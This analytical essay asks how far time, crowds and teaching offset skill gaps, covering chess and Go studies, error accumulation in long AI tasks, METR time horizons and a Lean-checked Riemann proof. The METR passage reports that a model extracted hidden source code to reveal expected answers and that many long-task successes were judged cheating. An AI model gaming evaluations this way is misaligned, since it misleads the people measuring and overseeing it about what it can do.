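Money, luck and who published first affect results in chess and Go much less than they affect records of scientific achievement. Both players see the whole board, there are no dice, and a child can learn the rules in an afternoon. Both games are finite, so anybody with enough time and paper could find the best move in any position by working backwards from every possible ending. Nobody will do this, because chess has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. But in principle everyone who knows the rules could play equally well, and every difference in strength comes from the resources players have or how they use them. LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about general intelligence, but both attributed imperfect human chess to limited time and memory.

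The chunks in a chess master's memory, which are familiar patterns of pieces, come from thousands of hours of earlier thinking and save time at the board. So we can use chess and Go to test how far more time during the game, or more people, can make up for a lack of this stored knowledge.

### What a rating measures

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use. If a player's opponent is rated d points higher, the player's expected score per game is

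E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Someone who is 800 points behind has d/400 = 2, so E = 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 in 100. That player can expect one win, or two draws, in about a hundred games. After each game a player gains or loses points in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

Magnus Carlsen had the highest human chess rating in November 2026, at 2823, and his peak was 2882. Stockfish, the strongest engine on the main volunteer-run rating list, was rated about 3650 in 2025. Subtracting Carlsen's 2026 rating from Stockfish's gives a gap of more than 800 points, which implies that Carlsen would score less than 1 point per 100 games.

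Subtracting ratings on two different lists isn't really legitimate. The formula uses only differences, so adding a thousand points to everyone on a list would change no prediction. Comparing two lists requires many games between their members, and top players have hardly played engines on equal terms since Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to the program Deep Fritz in 2006. Engines also play one another at different time limits from humans, often from openings that the organisers choose. The gap is certainly large, since nobody expects Carlsen to win an equal match against a top engine, but 800 points is a rough figure.

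### What extra time buys an engine

In 1982 the computer scientist Ken Thompson published tests of his chess machine Belle, in which versions that differed only in how far they looked ahead played one another. Looking five half-moves ahead instead of four added 335 rating points, while looking nine ahead instead of eight added only 120. If each extra half-move took about six times as long, which is typical for such programs, doubling the time added about 130 points for the first of these steps and 46 for the second.

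Extra thinking time helps stronger programs even less. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in 2018 by 155 wins to 6, with 839 draws. That 57% score corresponds to a rating lead of about 52 points. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish won only when AlphaZero had about a thirtieth. Cancelling the 52-point lead therefore took between three and five halvings of AlphaZero's time, so each halving lowered its rating by roughly 11 to 16 points.

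Some of this decline comes from the game itself. As two players approach perfect play, nearly all their games end in draws, however long either of them thinks.

### What extra time buys a person

*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) examined more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that players were less likely to find the best move when they thought for longer. In slow games, each extra minute on a move was associated with a drop of about 2 percentage points in that chance. The pattern held even after adjusting for how much work an engine needed to solve the position. Players think longest about the positions they find hardest, and they often get those wrong anyway, so the pattern gives no estimate of how much an extra minute helps a player in a given position.

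A better test changes the time limit for the same people. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the moves of 20 grandmasters who played one another in two tournaments at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands, with an average of three minutes a move in one and 7.5 seconds in the other. With less time, the share of moves that an engine marked as mistakes rose from 20% to 27%, and the average mistake grew from about one pawn's worth to one and a half. The average loss over all moves rose from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn, about the same as the losing side's average in the slow games (0.39).

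Both sides had less time in these games, so the results don't translate into rating points. Measuring the effect that way requires a player who is short of time against opponents who are not. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents simultaneously. According to Vidulich and Tsang, his performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646. Gobet and Simon considered this a small drop and took it as evidence that experts rely mostly on fast recognition. Critics replied that it would have moved the world's best player down to about 60th place.

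If Kasparov had between a quarter and an eighth of his usual time for each board, he lost 104 points over two to three halvings, or roughly 35 to 50 points for each. That is one man in a handful of exhibitions, but it allows a rough calculation of how much extra time a weaker player would need to draw level:

| Rating deficit | Expected score with equal time | Time needed at 50 points per doubling | Time needed at 35 points per doubling |
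|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 4 times as much | 7 times |
| 200 | 0.24 | 16 times | 52 times |
| 400 | 0.09 | 256 times | about 2,800 times |
| 800 | 0.01 | about 66,000 times | about 7.6 million times |

Extra thinking time makes up for a small gap in skill fairly easily. A player who is 100 rating points behind can catch up by thinking for twelve or twenty minutes a move when the opponent takes three. A player who is 800 points behind would need between four and a half months and 43 years for a single move. Even these estimates are probably too optimistic, because they assume that each doubling of thinking time adds as much strength as the last, and the engine results suggest that later doublings add less.

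The table assumes that players think with the knowledge they already have. Someone with 43 years to choose a move would do better to spend ten of them studying chess. They could also work through Stockfish's program by hand. In the 2018 match Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second, so a person who examined one a minute, without sleeping, would need some 6,800 years to reproduce one minute of its search. Deutsch's argument implies that this person would play as well as Stockfish, but they might not learn much about chess.

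### Crowds against champions

If one weak player can't get enough time to make up for less skill, many players might be able to share the work. In 1999 Kasparov, then world champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Both sides had a day for each move, and his opponents played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

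In 2024 the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of nearly 70,000 on Chess.com. Carlsen played more than 143,000 people there in 2025, again with a day per move and the crowd choosing its moves by vote. They played Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. After 32 moves the crowd forced a draw by repeatedly checking his king.

A draw with Carlsen is remarkable for a crowd of mostly ordinary players, since someone rated 1500 has an expected score against him of about 1 in 2,000. The crowd's size can't explain it. Even if 143,000 people could divide the thinking perfectly, they would have 143,000 times as much time as one player, which is about 17 doublings. At 35 to 50 points per doubling, that would raise a 1500 player to between about 2100 and 2350. Carlsen would still be a heavy favourite, and real crowds divide their thinking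 very badly.

Voting doesn't make up for less skill either. If each voter has a 55% chance of preferring the better of two moves, and they decide independently, a majority of thousands will almost certainly be right, but if the chance is 45%, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet worked this out for juries in 1785. In the positions that decide games against champions, the best move is often one that most players would reject.

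The crowds seem to have done well by finding skilled people and following them. Microsoft, which hosted the 1999 game, appointed four young players to recommend moves, and an online forum came to focus on the analysis of one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush. At move 58 her recommendation reached the website too late, and the voters chose a weaker move. The later crowds also included titled players. Some participants may have used engines too, which Chess.com forbids but can hardly rule out among 143,000 people. Three games are too few to give a crowd a rating, but they suggest that an organised group plays somewhat better than its best members and far better than its typical one.

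### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A weaker player could be taught what a stronger player knows instead of being given more time. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four of the world's best players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero cannot describe its knowledge, so they first had to extract it.

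AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and a search then uses the network to compare possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists, a vector v. For a given position, they took the line that AlphaZero preferred and several it had rejected, and looked for the vector that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

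Here z⁺(t) is the network's list of numbers t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the list at the same point in a rejected line. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every point, as it would be if the plan were to gain space, for example. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum keeps most of the vector's entries at zero, so that it contains as little as possible besides the concept.

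They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so the concepts were ones it had learned late. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct the concept's vector better from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human grandmasters' games. This removed 27% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

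The grandmasters worked on three or four concepts each. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
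|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One concept involved provoking a weakness that matters only much later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to attack a knight, inviting Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached in one move. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better. The grandmaster moved the bishop to that square directly, and without the pawn's advance the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four.

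This is encouraging, but the study had only four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves. They report a standard error of 0.12 on the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of eleven puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With that correction, the average gain would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but by a smaller margin.

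The players' comments suggest that they understood only part of what they had seen. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, identifies them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played something else. In a first-round puzzle about using space while a pawn behind, one of them found the right move but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. In a later puzzle on the same theme, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because a black rook could defend the extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations treated that rook as badly placed. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player hadn't learned the concept, and suggested that learning it might take more examples.

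The experiment had little chance of finding a concept that no person could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples. Their method also produced familiar concepts and ones that applied to a single position, so the share they discarded, 97.6%, doesn't measure how many concepts are beyond people.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for a decade, and nobody has filtered what they learn. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They measured how many percentage points of winning chance each move gave up compared with the move chosen by KataGo, a superhuman program.

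The quality of human Go play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available the following year. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. New moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones before the programs became available, and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

The professionals must have learned something more general than a list of the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues found that the improvement remained when they dropped the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games no longer match any earlier game by move 21, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game.

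Deutsch could cite this as support. The players' brains didn't change in 2016, so lack of knowledge had held them back, and they learned from a better source within a few years of its appearance. But generations of professionals who did little besides play and study Go had failed to find these ideas in 66 years.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) complicates both the timing and the result. It measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. It treated stone groups and contested areas as a network, linked any two whose predicted ownership tended to shift together when a stone was added at random, and reduced the network to one number. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this number stayed level until about 2008, when Go programs were improving but still weak. It then rose, and peaked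 between 2016 and 2019. So AlphaGo cannot have started the trend, though it may have sped it up.

Cerioli and colleagues also found that in evenly balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game as unresolved fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low. People have learned to enter the kind of position that the programs favour, but their working memory hasn't improved, and they still can't manage as many connected fights at once as the programs can.

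### Strong play without explanation

AlphaZero's strength is a poor guide to its understanding, because playing well doesn't require explaining why a move is good. According to 72news.ru, a Russian news site summarising an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero experiment, acknowledges that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. She also grants that a scientist would probably not be satisfied with solving problems without being able to explain the method to colleagues.

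A machine can also play superbly and still miss something that a person sees at once. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15. He slowly surrounded one of its large groups of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, and the program did not defend the group until too late. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to exploit it, but the trick was simple enough for Pelrine to learn and use without a computer's help.

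Some winning moves may have no explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and the longest forced win takes 549 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked of an earlier record-length win that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. As with the Go moves that experts found alien, nobody has shown whether these wins have no principle behind them or one too intricate for a person to use.

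Chess and Go also have fixed rules and a fixed definition of winning, and a program can play millions of games a day and find out who won each one. AlphaZero learned from those results. A biologist may wait months for the result of one experiment, and must first decide which question is worth asking, so a machine's advantage in chess may not carry over to biology. It is more likely to carry over to mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof as reliably as it can recognise checkmate.

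## Long tasks: how errors add up in language models and people

One wrong step can spoil the rest of a long calculation or proof, whereas a chess player can make a mistake and still win because the opponent makes mistakes too. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is about 37% for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

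Repeating each step and taking a vote helps a great deal. Suppose three people do the same step independently, each with a 1% chance of error, and the majority wins. The majority is wrong only if two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The chain of 100 steps now succeeds 97% of the time and the chain of 1,000 steps 74% of the time, for three times the work.

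Voting only works if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that every voter gets wrong, and that ordinary slips bring each voter's total error rate to 1%. Voting corrects most of the slips but can't correct the shared mistakes. The chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds 29% of the time with three voters, and at most 37% of the time with any number of voters.

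Voting also requires comparing answers, which is easy for sums but hard for research plans. An unnoticed mistake becomes an assumption in later steps, so someone who checks only those steps, however carefully, will find nothing wrong.

### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

Researchers can study this problem in language models with puzzles that have a simple rule and an adjustable length. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg along in the same direction. Each move in between is the only legal one that does not move the smallest disk.

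*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles: swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying people across a river. It compared reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on the shortest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the longest. Even with the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of disks.

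A small constant error rate would make accuracy collapse to zero even without a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, with seven disks 28% of the time and with ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, often made its first mistake on ten disks at around move 100, as expected with a 1% error rate. On the river puzzle, which takes only eleven moves, the same model went wrong after about four, too early for accumulated slips to be the cause. It had to search for the right order of crossings, with no simple rule to follow.

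Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he credited mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the river puzzles have no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of people cannot all cross in a boat for three, so the models were bound to score zero on those puzzles. This is a serious flaw in the scoring of the large river puzzles, but it does not explain the failures on small ones.

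Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of room to write their answers. That is plausible for thirteen disks, where listing the moves at ten tokens each would take about 80,000 tokens and Apple allowed only 64,000. But the models were already failing at ten disks, which need only about 10,000. Lawsen's best evidence was that the models could write a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They evidently had the rule, so Apple's Tower of Hanoi test mostly measured whether a model could apply it a thousand times without a mistake.

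A slip can mean choosing the wrong move, or choosing the right one and then losing track of where the pieces are. *LEAD* (2026) separates these two errors by having models write down both the move and the resulting position at every step. It also describes how to keep old errors from confusing a model by showing it only the current position, without the history, and asking for one move.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had used this idea on a much larger scale in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). For each move, their system, MAKER, gives fresh copies of a language model the current position, the previous move and the rule. The copies vote, and MAKER accepts a move once it is a set number of votes ahead of any other. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these are more likely to be wrong. Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and a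 required lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle without an error.

The models Apple tested also had the rule, but still failed at a thousandth of that length. So knowing a rule does not guarantee being able to carry it through, and the remedy can be for someone to organise the model's work differently. Meyerson and colleagues could do this because they knew that the position and the last move are enough to choose the next move, so each copy could safely work without the rest of the history. A scientist with a new problem usually doesn't know how to divide it up, and finding out may be most of the work.

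A person solving the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks at one move a second would need about twelve days without sleep, and would also almost certainly make a mistake somewhere. We wouldn't conclude from a mistake at move 700 that they hadn't understood the puzzle.

### A half-life for AI agents

Most long tasks are not a million nearly identical steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of more varied tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why models do worse on METR's longer tasks. Perhaps a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

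2^(−t/h)

where h is the model's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time, and three days' work an eighth of the time.

The model also predicts that a task must be about a third as long as the half-life for an 80% chance of success, a seventh as long for 90%, and a seventieth for 99%. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks, about a quarter as long. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. He suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which have to succeed, and that the language models of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

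People did not fit the model of a constant failure rate. In METR's data they completed about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those lasting twelve hours. By Ord's rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate, the model predicts 25% at three hours, 6.25% at six and 0.4% at twelve. Ord gave the twelve-hour prediction as 6.25%, so people exceeded it by far more than he said.

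Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula from survival analysis, the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is

exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale, and κ determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if κ is 1, which gives Ord's formula, and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values of κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and estimated κ at about 0.6 for the typical model.

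The difference is large on very long and very short tasks, as calculations from the formula show for a mind that completes twelve-hour tasks half the time:

| κ | Chance of completing a 96-hour task | Longest task completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ord's first model) | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical AI model) | 9% | 37 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 22% | half a second |

Half a second is absurd, since a person who can do twelve-hour jobs can surely be trusted with a one-minute job. The formula fits the middle of the data reasonably well but can be badly wrong at the extremes. Hamilton found that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, and each fitted seven models better than the other did. Ord notes that the two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, which he calls deeply uncertain.

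The falling risk may also come from mixing different tasks or people. Suppose half the tasks of a given length are easy and half are hard, and the risk is constant within each. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the tasks that haven't yet failed are mostly easy, and the average risk appears to fall even though no person or model has recovered from an error. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates by task length cannot rule it out.

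Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated attempts. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk falls because models recover as they go along, two successes at the shorter task should be less likely than one at the longer task. In METR's original data, two successes were more common than they would be with a constant or falling risk, at least on Zhao's assumptions. Either the risk rises during a task, or human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for a machine. The result for METR's newer data depends on how METR obtained the human times. The difference in κ between people and models therefore doesn't prove that people are better at correcting themselves, although they may well be.

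### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 50% success. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

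METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. MAKER would be little help with such a task because its model copies keep no memory of earlier failures.

The figures at 50% and 80% are far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates for that model from December 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for the best public models in February and March 2026.

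| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Best public models, early 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 61) | About 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |

The psychologist Gary Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is no guide to reliable performance. He has a point, since that rate is too low for work like accounting. But it is useful when somebody can easily check the result and try again. If attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time.

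Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Trying again helps with the mixed third, but not with the tasks the agent always fails.

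METR can measure a model's horizon only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. METR (2026) then found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If a scorer misses such a run, it wrongly counts the run as a success.

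METR's newest measurements come from November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence about models' ability to speed up AI research. Faisal (2026), crediting The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

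Success rates are also lower on real work than on METR's software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Under Ord's first model, doubling the length should have squared the success rate, cutting it from 46% to 21%. It fell only to 35%, so length alone does not explain why most of these tasks were hard. The kind of work made a bigger difference, as agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% in writing the code that serves models to users.

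In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He says that extrapolating METR's earlier results gives figures 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the discrepancy arises because METR bases task length on professionals who are new to the task, while a company's own researchers know their code and may do the same task several times faster, so it counts as shorter. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also argues that METR's human testers were too few and too unrepresentative to establish how long the tasks take people. The time horizon is therefore better for comparing models with each other than with people.

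### Mistakes in human proofs

People make slips in routine work at about the rate in the example that opened this section. Raymond Panko, an information scientist who collected studies of spreadsheets, found mistakes in a few per cent of cells. At a 2% error rate, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas would be completely right only 13% of the time.

Mathematicians take much more care, but their published proofs still contain errors. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in 1995 that, on anecdotal evidence, as many as a third of papers in mathematical journals contain real mistakes, including false theorems. No one has checked a random sample of proofs thoroughly enough to confirm or refute that figure. Some mistakes go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Max Dehn published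 a proof of a basic lemma in topology in 1910. Hellmuth Kneser noticed the gap in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos finally proved the lemma in 1957.

Referees find some mistakes before publication but miss many. Nick Katz was checking Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993 when his questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. In an experiment by Sara Schroter and colleagues, published in 2008, reviewers for a medical journal read papers with nine major errors planted in them and found fewer than three on average. Mathematicians also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 of them whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and their answers differed substantially. Those who had accepted it usually didn't change their minds when they heard the objection.

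Mathematicians discover other mistakes when somebody proves a result that contradicts a published one. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to a theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky, later a Fields medallist, had published with Mikhail Kapranov. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear which side had made the mistake. Voevodsky believed his own proof until 2013. He later wrote that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. Many readers can therefore miss the same error, just as a majority vote fails when every voter makes the same mistake. This problem helped persuade Voevodsky that computers should check proofs.

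Many wrong proofs can be repaired. Dehn's lemma and the four-colour theorem both had wrong proofs but turned out to be true, and Kempe's method for four colours became the basis of the computer-assisted proof of 1976. Mathematicians rarely rely only on a chain of steps. They also test a claim on special cases, compare it with neighbouring results, and grow suspicious if it proves too much. A slip that would ruin a calculation may then only delay them by a year. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right is therefore too pessimistic for people who work like this, though it is about right for anyone who must follow a long derivation with no independent way to tell whether the answer makes sense.

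### The price of reliability

MAKER's voting rule allows an exact estimate of what reliability costs. If each vote is wrong with probability p, and the system waits until one answer is k votes ahead, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

provided that the votes are independent and all the wrong ones agree, which is the worst case. A step then takes about k/(1 − 2p) votes on average. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, the chance of a wrong answer at each step must be no more than about one in twenty million. The last column assumes that a person needs 72 seconds for each vote, so a single pass through the million steps takes 20,000 hours.

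| Error rate per vote | Lead required | Average votes per step | Hours for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 82,000 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 | 1 million |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | 4.2 million |

With voting, somebody who errs once in a hundred steps can complete a million steps with about four times the work of doing each step once, and a task ten times longer would need only one more vote per step. An unreliable mind can therefore complete very long tasks, as long as it can divide them up and compare answers. But the work required rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%, and beyond that point voting makes the results worse, as Condorcet found for juries.

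A working life of 100,000 hours falls between the second and third rows. Of two people who know the same rule, one with a 1% error rate could finish the million steps in a career, while one with a 10% error rate would need two. Lowering the error rate through practice, or using a better concept to cut the number of steps, may take less work than more voting. The less accurate person can also share the work with colleagues, who are less likely than copies of one program to make the same mistakes as each other, but then none of them will have worked through the whole chain.

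## A proof too long to read: the Riemann hypothesis in 2026

In November 2026 a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody, including him, fully understood the proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all those other points have real part 1/2, so they lie on one straight line.

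The zeros determine how evenly primes fall along the number line. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and it misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x is below √x × ln x / (8π) once x is above a few thousand. For a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. Mathematicians had counted primes far beyond a trillion without finding an exception, but counting cannot check every number.

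### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he thought that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the hypothesis. He published no paper, but released the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). It also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how many primes occur in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

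On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the Lean language and its library of formal mathematics, announced that the proof was correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches their checks to four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days earlier for any Lean proof written by an AI. Buzzard asked whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference.

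A person needs to check only that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The statement takes a few lines, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it well over a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. Two programs confirmed that his final theorem matches it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran checkers that other programmers wrote separately from Lean's kernel. One accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three.

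Like the voters in the last section, independent checkers catch one another's errors only if they don't make the same ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But all the checkers rely on the same definitions in Mathlib, and a mistake there would affect them all. People had to read the definitions to rule that out.

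On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it for months, and the draft was still unfinished. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Computers took about a day to settle whether 17 million lines were right, but months of expert reading had not settled this for Masullo's 940 pages.

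### The 250,000 pages

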